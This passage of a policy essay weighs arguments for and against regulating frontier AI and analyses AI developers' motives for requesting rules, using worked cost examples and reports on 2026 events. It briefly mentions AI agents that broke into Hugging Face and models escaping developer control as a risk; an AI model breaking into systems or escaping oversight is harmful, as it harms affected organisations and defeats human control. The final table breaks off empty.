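Some of the missing knowledge is easy to obtain. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. A reporting rule also needs money for staff, because reports are of little use to an agency that cannot interpret them.

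Hayek's point is a stronger objection to rules that tell developers exactly how to make a model safe than to rules that set a goal and let developers choose the method. Even with the second kind of rule, officials still have to check whether the method worked.

### Acting too early or too late

A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows what it will do. Once its effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

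Winter and Bullock give the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of acting too early. Congress passed this law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet worked better. European lawmakers had a similar experience with the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

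How much this matters depends on how easily a government can repeal a rule and how quickly it could introduce one later. Suppose a rule costs $5 billion a year, and there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, in which case the rule prevents $40 billion of harm a year. In one year, everyone will know whether AI is dangerous. The table shows the gain over ten years from acting now instead of waiting to find out.

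| | A later rule could start at once | A later rule would take three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Government can repeal the rule if AI proves safe | +$7bn | +$38.5bn |
| The rule stays for all ten years | −$24.5bn | +$7bn |

In the first year, the rule costs $5 billion and prevents an expected $12 billion of harm, for a gain of $7 billion. If government cannot repeal it, there is a 70% chance of wasting $5 billion a year for nine more years, an expected loss of $31.5 billion. But if waiting would leave people unprotected for three extra years, acting now saves an expected $31.5 billion. These two amounts are equal here, but a small change in the assumptions would make one larger than the other.

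Regulation is often, but not always, hard to undo. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by revoking an executive order. Changing a statute is much harder, since Congress must act, and only 27 bills became law in 2023. An expiry date makes a rule easier to drop, because Congress would have to vote to keep it. Congress could also pass a rule now that takes effect only if models reach a stated level of danger, which would shorten the delay if they do. Both remedies address Collingridge's dilemma better than a general preference for acting early or late.

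### Thresholds that stop tracking the danger

A threshold based on training cost, like one based on computing power, becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $300 million this year, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A law that covers models costing more than $100 million would apply now, but not in two years, when a model with the same ability would cost only $33 million. The government could lower the threshold to $30 million, but the law would then also cover a harmless $40 million model.

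California came close to making this mistake. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was among the best available. The final training run of R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, but Winter and Bullock reasonably conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months.

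They recommend letting an agency define which models the law covers, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but companies then cannot be sure the definition won't change. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and lawmakers probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups.

Even a law designed to be flexible can lock in the wrong choice. The EU AI Act lets officials update many of its details, but its text applies the rules to models instead of companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the obligations that follow.

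A threshold can still be useful for deciding which models to examine first. If a harmless model crosses it, a testing requirement would only make the developer pay for a test, whereas a ban would deprive everyone of the product.

### Politicians and distant harm

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist's essay on an online forum, argues that politicians often gain more from short-term benefits than from preventing harm that arrives after they leave office. It contrasts them with a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years, who has a reason to repair it even if they plan to sell this year, because the buyer will pay more for a sound roof.

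A rule that costs $5 billion now and prevents $20 billion of harm in ten years is worthwhile at a 7% discount rate, because the benefit is worth about $10 billion today. A politician who halves the weight of a future benefit for every two years of delay would value the same benefit at only $0.6 billion and vote against the rule.

The evidence from AI policy is suggestive at best. Senators called for new criminal and civil liability after the break-ins of 2026, when the harm was fresh. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor, but Congress is slow to pass most laws.

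Politicians can also be too cautious. Demsetz pointed out that they fear losing office, and he thought they had held back postal improvements that might have caused layoffs. Governments might likewise delay useful AI to protect jobs while neglecting the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Government short-sightedness is a weak argument for leaving AI to the market, since a government that ignores distant harm does no worse than a developer that also ignores it. The greater danger is that government does nothing for years and then overreacts to a disaster. Legislators can reduce this danger by giving some decisions to unelected officials, although voters then have less control over those decisions.

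### Powers that officials can abuse

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against companies it dislikes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Both restrictions may have had good safety reasons, but outsiders have little chance of judging them when decisions are negotiated in private.

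A more worrying case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Winter and Bullock wrote in April that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened measures that included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a genuine emergency.

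In both cases the government relied on powers it already had, so refusing to pass an AI safety law would not have prevented the abuse. A new law could list the grounds for blocking a model, require officials to publish their reasons, and let the company seek a fast appeal in court. These limits would help only if judges ruled quickly, because a delay of a few weeks can cost a developer a lot of business.

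Some powers are also harder to abuse than others. Winter and Bullock argue that measures such as testing models add little to the danger, and an agency skilled at testing can do much less harm to its critics than one that can shut them down. Officials can also fail by serving the companies they regulate, and this risk matters when interpreting developers' own requests for rules.

### Harm that crosses borders

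Even a competent and honest national government has a reason to do too little about a worldwide risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a disaster would harm everyone equally, a US government that counts only its own residents counts about 4% of the loss. US agencies that follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4 do roughly this in their main totals.

In the worked example, an accident costs the developer $50 billion and other people $950 billion. In the table, the developer is American, and the US government requires whatever safety spending is best for the people whose losses it counts.

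| Whose loss the government counts | Loss counted | Safety spending required | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | $50bn | $1.6bn | 2% |
| The developer's and 4% of other people's | $88bn | $2.2bn | 1.1% |
| The developer's and a quarter of other people's | $288bn | $3.4bn | 0.35% |
| Everyone's | $1,000bn | $4.6bn | 0.1% |

The 4% figure suits a harm that falls equally on everyone. For damage to property and business, the U.S. share may be closer to a quarter, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Either way, even a rule that was perfect for the United States would leave more risk than is best for the world. But for the worst disasters, 4% of the loss is still enormous. In the earlier break-even example, a tiny cut in the chance of losing one American in ten justified a $5 billion rule without counting any foreign lives.

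The second problem is that strict rules may move AI development to other countries. Suppose one country's labs create a 5% yearly risk of disaster, and a rule would reduce it to 3% if they all stayed. If a quarter of the work moved to a country where doing all of it would carry an 8% risk, the overall risk would be 4.25%. The rule would then achieve less than half of the intended reduction, and if more than 40% of the work moved, the risk would be higher than without the rule.

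Users can also switch to openly released models, as Hugging Face's staff did when investigating the break-in. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once people have copied it, so a rule that pushes users towards open models may be hard to correct.

Governments can limit this movement by regulating sales as well as development within their borders. The EU can restrict European sales of a model no matter where the developer trained it, so foreign developers who want European customers have a reason to comply. Sales rules do little about models that are free to download or that companies use only internally.

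The forum essay compares AI to global pollution, which no country can solve alone. One commenter doubted that governments could cooperate on AI, given that they had failed to avoid building nuclear weapons. But the commenter also pointed out that the countries that built them still kept plutonium off the open market. So rivalry between states need not stop each one from controlling its own companies.

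### US and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so an agreement between them could solve much of the border problem. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September. Later that month, President Xi visited Washington, where he urged safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026).

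The two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both and gives November as the date of the next exchange. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel. By November 17, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

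Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

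The US and China continued to compete throughout. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same week the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government has publicly committed to spending more on safety or developing AI more slowly. A warning through the incident channel could still reduce harm by giving the other country time to prepare. But sending one is embarrassing, and much of the benefit goes to a rival, so each country has a reason to stay quiet unless it expects the other to return the favour.

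The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate before they trust each other. The United States can have a security interest in making the race safer without sharing its models or slowing down. This argument is plausible for accidents that neither country wants, but much less so for limits on pace, where each side would lose by keeping a promise that the other broke.

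### Building the capacity to regulate later

Some people accept that developers neglect part of the harm to outsiders but still oppose strong intervention now. Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments would require reports and audits, protect whistleblowers, test models, help developers guard against theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. Winter and Bullock also oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a 2025 bill.

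In the timing example, a government that prepares moves from the right-hand column to the left, because it can act as soon as it learns that AI is dangerous. If it was going to wait anyway, preparing saves an expected $31.5 billion. That is a strong argument for preparing, even if AI turns out to be fairly safe.

The case for spending an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation is weaker. The argument is that so much is at stake that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost. But to justify its cost, a $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of working must produce at least $200 billion in benefits if it works, and many programmes would not.

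The best objection to radical optionality is that a government can know about a danger without being able to stop it. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible authority, but most of their specific proposals concern information, staff and security, and they leave out broader emergency powers because of the risk of abuse. If a test showed that a new model could help someone start an epidemic, the government might know at once but need months to pass a law. Meanwhile, the developer in the worked example would still spend only $1.6 billion on safety.

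Passing conditional rules in advance would close much of this gap. Winter and Bullock themselves suggest such rules, and adopting them would go beyond preparation.

### Putting society's resilience first

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will improve quickly and transform society, but that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. AI might discover drugs faster, for example, but hospitals cannot use them until clinical trials are complete. Two of the three had made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which likened AI to electricity and the internet.

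Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely mainly on controlling the models or slowing their development. They accept that slowing development can give society valuable time, but they want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing the risk.

Resilience also protects against foreign and open models, which is a great advantage. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, so its own defences mattered more than the developer's monitoring. In the worked example, better defences that halved the harm to other people would cut the expected loss from $20 billion to $10.5 billion, even if the developer changed nothing.

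Resilience makes potential victims pay for protection against a risk someone else creates. The developer in the example could reduce the expected loss by $19 billion for $3 billion of extra safety spending. If halving the harm through better defences cost society $6 billion, it would still be worth doing, but it would cost twice as much as the extra safety spending and reduce the expected loss by only half as much. Doing both may be better still. Halving the harm lowers the best level of safety spending only from $4.6 billion to about $4 billion, so there is still a case for making developers more careful.

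The bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may not slow its harms. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face took three days and did not need anyone there to adopt AI. Resilience also helps least in a disaster that leaves few people to recover from it.

### Leaving innovation free until harm is shown

The most permissive view comes from libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards, but would not write new rules for AI in advance. People could discover uses that no regulator would have thought to approve, and courts would deal with harm when it happened. Supporters can point to the early internet, and to strict nuclear regulation that arguably kept dirtier power stations running.

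For most products, correcting mistakes after they appear is a sensible default. If a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, the first mistakes do little harm and its maker can fix them. A rule that tried to prevent every such mistake could easily do more harm than it prevented, and the lost benefits would be hard to see.

The argument for waiting until harm occurs fails when the first clear harm might be a catastrophe. A rule that costs $5 billion a year costs more in a day than a $10 million accident, but a $1 trillion accident costs as much as 200 years of the rule. Existing law also offers little protection against the larger accident, since the developer could not pay for the damage and investigators might never trace it to its source. Winter and Bullock observe that nobody would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons until one of them caused harm. Frontier models are not yet comparable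 to nuclear weapons, but waiting to regulate them means assuming that they won't become so before lawmakers can respond.

A policy of regulating AI only after harm has been shown would always act too late to prevent a catastrophe if only past victims counted as evidence. If test results and near misses also count, the break-ins of 2026 are already evidence, but someone has to run the tests and publish the results. Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish the worst results, so even a government that wanted to leave innovation free would need to require some disclosure.

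## Judging why AI developers ask to be regulated

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly asked for mandatory rules on their own products. Some people take this as strong evidence of danger, because companies rarely ask to be regulated. Others suspect that the rules would mainly help the companies asking for them. Economists have studied such requests for decades, and their theories can be used to identify which details of a proposal to check.

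### Why companies sometimes want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because an industry has far more at stake than any one member of the public. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors, and 100 million customers each pay $5 more a year as a result, giving five established companies an extra $100 million each. Each company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers will take the time to fight it to save $5.

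Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers relied on trucks, and lower limits where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks most directly. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added moral motives to this account in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists thought drinking was wrong and campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also made the bootleggers richer.

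Baptists and bootleggers would disagree about the details, because Baptists also want the police to arrest bootleggers. A proposal's details are therefore better evidence of what its supporters want than its general aim is. In AI, one person can have both motives. An executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe may also own shares that would rise if rivals had to slow down.

### What each explanation predicts

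A developer may ask for regulation to escape a race that it cannot leave by itself. In the earlier example of two labs, each would gain $10 billion from a law that made them both careful. Asking for that law would also be self-interested, but the public would gain far more from it than the labs would.

A developer may instead support a rule because it raises rivals' costs more than its own. It may want a weak national law that pre-empts stricter state laws, or a limit on what victims can claim in court. Or it may mainly want to reassure customers and investors, in which case calling for regulation in a speech may work as well as getting a law passed.

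| Explanation | Who the rule covers | Who can afford to comply | Does it restrain the developer asking? | What the developer seeks in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from a race | Every close rival, abroad as well if possible | All of them | Yes, in ways that cost it sales | The same strict rule it asks for in public |
| Raising rivals' costs | Smaller rivals and makers of open models | The developer asking, but not its rivals | Only by requiring what it already does | Few exemptions and expensive procedures |
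| Pre-emption or limited liability | All developers, under one national law | Everyone, because the law is weak | Less than the laws it would replace | An end to state rules, or protection from lawsuits |
| Reassurance | Whoever signs | Everyone | Hardly, because promises are voluntary or vague | Little, or delay |

The last column is usually the most informative, because a company gets credit for its speeches whether or not a law follows.

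### Licences in 2023, opposition in 2024

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence, and independent experts would audit the models. He added that the rules should not slow start-ups or open-source developers. OpenAI would have needed a licence but was among the companies best placed to get one.

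But the following month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the EU AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. This is consistent with its request for strict regulation if OpenAI feared only future systems. Still, the company was resisting a rule that was close to becoming law while asking for a strict one that nobody had drafted.

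In 2024, AI developers had to take a position on an actual bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions from companies developing the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, but no comparable bill was close to passing in Congress. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, supported SB 1047.

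Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a planned state agency and limiting enforcement before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of them, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei later described this as a pragmatic strategy of seeking the strictest rules that could pass. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his account, notes that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates criticised the strategy.

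SB 1047 would have exempted small start-ups, so the opposition of three of the largest developers is evidence against the idea that big companies welcome any rule they can afford. Their opposition fits better with a preference for a national law that might be weaker or never pass. OpenAI's statements in 2025 also fit that preference. In March it asked the White House to relieve companies of burdensome state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Amodei, however, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer.

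### The requests of summer 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asked for much more regulation than Anthropic had previously supported. He wrote that the company had backed only disclosure rules because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and an early law might miss them. He now proposed that qualified outsiders should test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism.

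The proposal would restrain Anthropic's own best models, as the race explanation predicts. It would also cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that did little testing.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July. Its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It asked for government help in developing tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone was slowing down together.

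The petition's signers asked for almost exactly what a participant in a race would ask for. But they promised nothing, and they signed as employees, so the petition committed no company to any law.

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the rules should cover the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems and leave out start-ups and small developers. He wanted states to keep raising their standards until Congress acted, so that Congress could adopt a baseline that already existed.

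Lehane also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. By then, all four had passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. An endorsement can still help at that stage, but it helps less than support before lawmakers vote. One of the four, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, would mainly restrain gene-synthesis companies rather than AI developers.

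### Amodei's September plan and its critics

Three days later Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and he asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Under his plan, developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Pacing, he wrote, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

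That phrase is an unusually frank statement of the race explanation. It could also describe leading companies agreeing to protect their positions, which is why competition law makes such agreements difficult.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race. Anthropic wanted the government to make every AI developer adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the company's employees at the next desk, he expected them to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also pointed out that bank supervisors work inside banks only because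 the law requires it.

The point about pay is a good reason to put evaluators on a public payroll. The point about Anthropic's existing practices is harder to interpret, because a company might ask the law to require what it already does either to burden its rivals or to make them match a costly precaution it has adopted. A request for something the company does not yet do is better evidence of its motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised the developers from a similar position, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

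### A voluntary accord at the White House

The next agreement called for much less. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

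The White House and leading developers also released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. It is unclear whether the Joint Commitment fills in the accord's details or is separate from it. Both are voluntary, so a developer that broke either would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

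The accord fits the reassurance explanation best. It gave the companies a public promise to point to and required little of them. But a company that wanted a strict law would also have had reason to sign, because refusing would have annoyed the president without producing a better law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility.

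### The draft bill that leaked

On October 16, *Politico* published a federal bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

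In June, Amodei had compared his proposal to US aircraft regulation. An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before it sells a plane, but under the draft, a developer could sell a model unless the government won in court.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after releasing their Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Both bills would require outside evaluators and override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported.

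The two bills differ in how strict they are:

- The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.
- The draft told the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, it did not mention the harm from leaving the model available.
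- The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Anthropic's text was better on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that policymakers had asked to see the June proposal as a bill. The company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for, even if it would like more.

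Hashim suggested a fifth explanation, that Anthropic wanted protection from a government that had already targeted it. The company had good reason to worry after the June export controls and its dispute with the Department of War. That fear could explain why the draft required the government to go to court. It does not explain the self-certified evaluators or the override of state laws, because neither would protect Anthropic from the White House. The pre-emption explanation predicts both of those provisions.

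Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### The statements of 30 November

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day. Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that government be able to block training as well as releases.

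Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and said each lab should prove its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Of the three proposals, Amodei's was the closest to something Congress could turn into a bill.

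Amodei's proposed waiting period is important evidence about motive. AI models increasingly help to build their successors, so a delay would limit one of the main ways Anthropic itself speeds up development. Karpf's charge that the company asks only for what it already does fits this proposal less well than it fitted the September plan. Anthropic had taken some similar steps voluntarily, including the six-week delay to its next model, but Amodei called them first steps that the company still hoped to formalise.

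Democrats were also due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders had backed calls for legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A developer that expects a strict law has reason to propose a milder one first. Amodei's request fits this motive poorly, since he asked for more in November than Anthropic's draft had offered in October.

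On December 7 he answered a critic in a post. 凤凰网科技 reports that he admitted Anthropic should not have presented its draft as if it were a complete bill, and that the section on state laws was too broad. He said the company would support all five of his November principles, with federal law mainly setting minimum requirements that states could exceed. Anthropic's position on the 2027 bills will show whether he meant it, particularly if one of them is strict and has the votes to pass.

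### Whether a speed limit protects the leader

AI developers' desire for relief from a race with their competitors explains the July petition and the November proposals better than the other explanations do. But a limit on the pace of development can also help whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect.

Suppose the leading lab produces a new generation of models every five months. Its rival is six months behind but needs only four months per generation, so it gains a month each time and catches up after 30 months. If a waiting period adds three months to every generation at both labs, the rival still gains a month each time but takes 48 months to catch up, so the leader stays ahead for another year and a half. A rule that limited each lab to one generation every eight months would preserve the lead indefinitely.

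The leader may therefore support pacing for a mixture of reasons. Support from its rivals is more convincing, because they would give up a chance to catch up. Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI in September, yet Altman agreed with Amodei's first essay within hours, and Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition. OpenAI later called for shared limits that would bind it as well, although it has not said how strict they should be.

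### Sacks's objection about fixed costs

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
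|---|---|
| $60bn | 0.03% |
| $500m | 4% |
| $50m | 40% |

The largest company could easily afford to comply with a rule like this, but the smallest would probably close or sell itself to a larger one. The rule would raise rivals' costs even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety.

The usual reply to Sacks's objection is that most proposals exempt small developers. OpenAI wanted its rules to cover a handful of laboratories, Amodei's June proposal set a computing-power threshold, and several state laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue would then pay nothing, and the simplest form of the objection would fail.

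But the exemption solves only part of the problem. A company that grows past $500 million in revenue suddenly owes $20 million, which would be 40% of its profit if it earned a 10% margin. It might stay small or sell itself to avoid the bill. The competitors that worry a leading lab most are also likely to be too large to qualify for the exemption.

Exempt companies may also lose customers. In August the leading developers agreed to let the government review some of their models before release, under a framework that officials did not publish. Open models appeared to fall outside it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some people in the industry feared customers would therefore prefer "government-approved" closed models. The article also quotes Adam Thierer, who called the arrangement "de facto licensing".

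The most serious problem with exempting small developers is safety. VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. As training gets cheaper, an exempt developer may be able to build models that only the largest companies could build before. Lawmakers would then have to either leave the danger unaddressed or extend the rule to small companies, which would raise Sacks's objection again. Government could avoid this choice by paying for a small developer's tests. That would be a reasonable use of public money because most of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the developer.

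The waiting period is different because its cost grows with the size of the business. If the delay cost a developer 1% of its sales for three months, a company with $60 billion in annual revenue would lose $150 million and one with $50 million would lose $125,000, the same share of revenue. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against audits and paperwork than against pacing.

### Limits on developers' own liability

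OpenAI has supported a limit on AI developers' liability, which a developer that wanted to pay for the harm it causes would not do. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that the company had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, covering disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for such a disaster if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

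Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Illinois later passed SB 315, which requires audits and had the support of both companies.

A protection like this would weaken one of the few existing reasons for developers to take care. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion to lose spends about $0.7 billion more on safety because of liability. SB 3444 would have removed much of that incentive, even for a careless developer, as long as it was not reckless. The best argument for limiting liability is that unlimited liability can keep useful models off the market. But SB 3444 offered protection in return for published reports, and a developer could publish them without making its model much safer.

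OpenAI's later support for stricter state laws suggests that pre-emption was not its main aim by September. Its support for SB 3444 still matters, because a developer can accept audits and still want protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's record on liability is better, but its changes to SB 1047 and its October draft both made it harder for government to act before a disaster.

### Reassuring customers and investors

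The requests also came while both companies were raising very large sums. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before stock market listings and the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of human extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

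Lehane himself gave a commercial reason when he wrote that people and institutions will not adopt a technology they do not trust. That reason is not improper. Food companies also benefit when customers believe inspectors are honest.

The financial evidence about developers' motives is ambiguous. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make confident decisions about safety, while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

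*Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of Amodei's second essay. One day's trading does not show that the essay caused the rise. Investors may have liked the plan, expected Congress to ignore it or been reacting to something else.

Reassurance probably explains some of the timing of these requests and much of their publicity. It explains less of their content, because a company could reassure customers without giving government the power to stop its training runs. Anthropic had also been asking for some regulation for several years before its listing.

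### Why motive does not settle the argument

No single motive explains AI developers' whole record on regulation, and OpenAI's record differs from Anthropic's. But even a complete account of their motives would not show whether government should regulate frontier AI. A locksmith who says a door has a weak lock will profit from selling a new one, but the lock may still be weak, and the owner can check it.

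A developer's motive matters more when nobody else can check its claims. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that an unreleased model is as dangerous as its developer says, and there is an 80% chance that the developer will warn people if the danger is real. How much the warning should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the developer would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real.

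| Chance of the warning if there is no danger | Reader's belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
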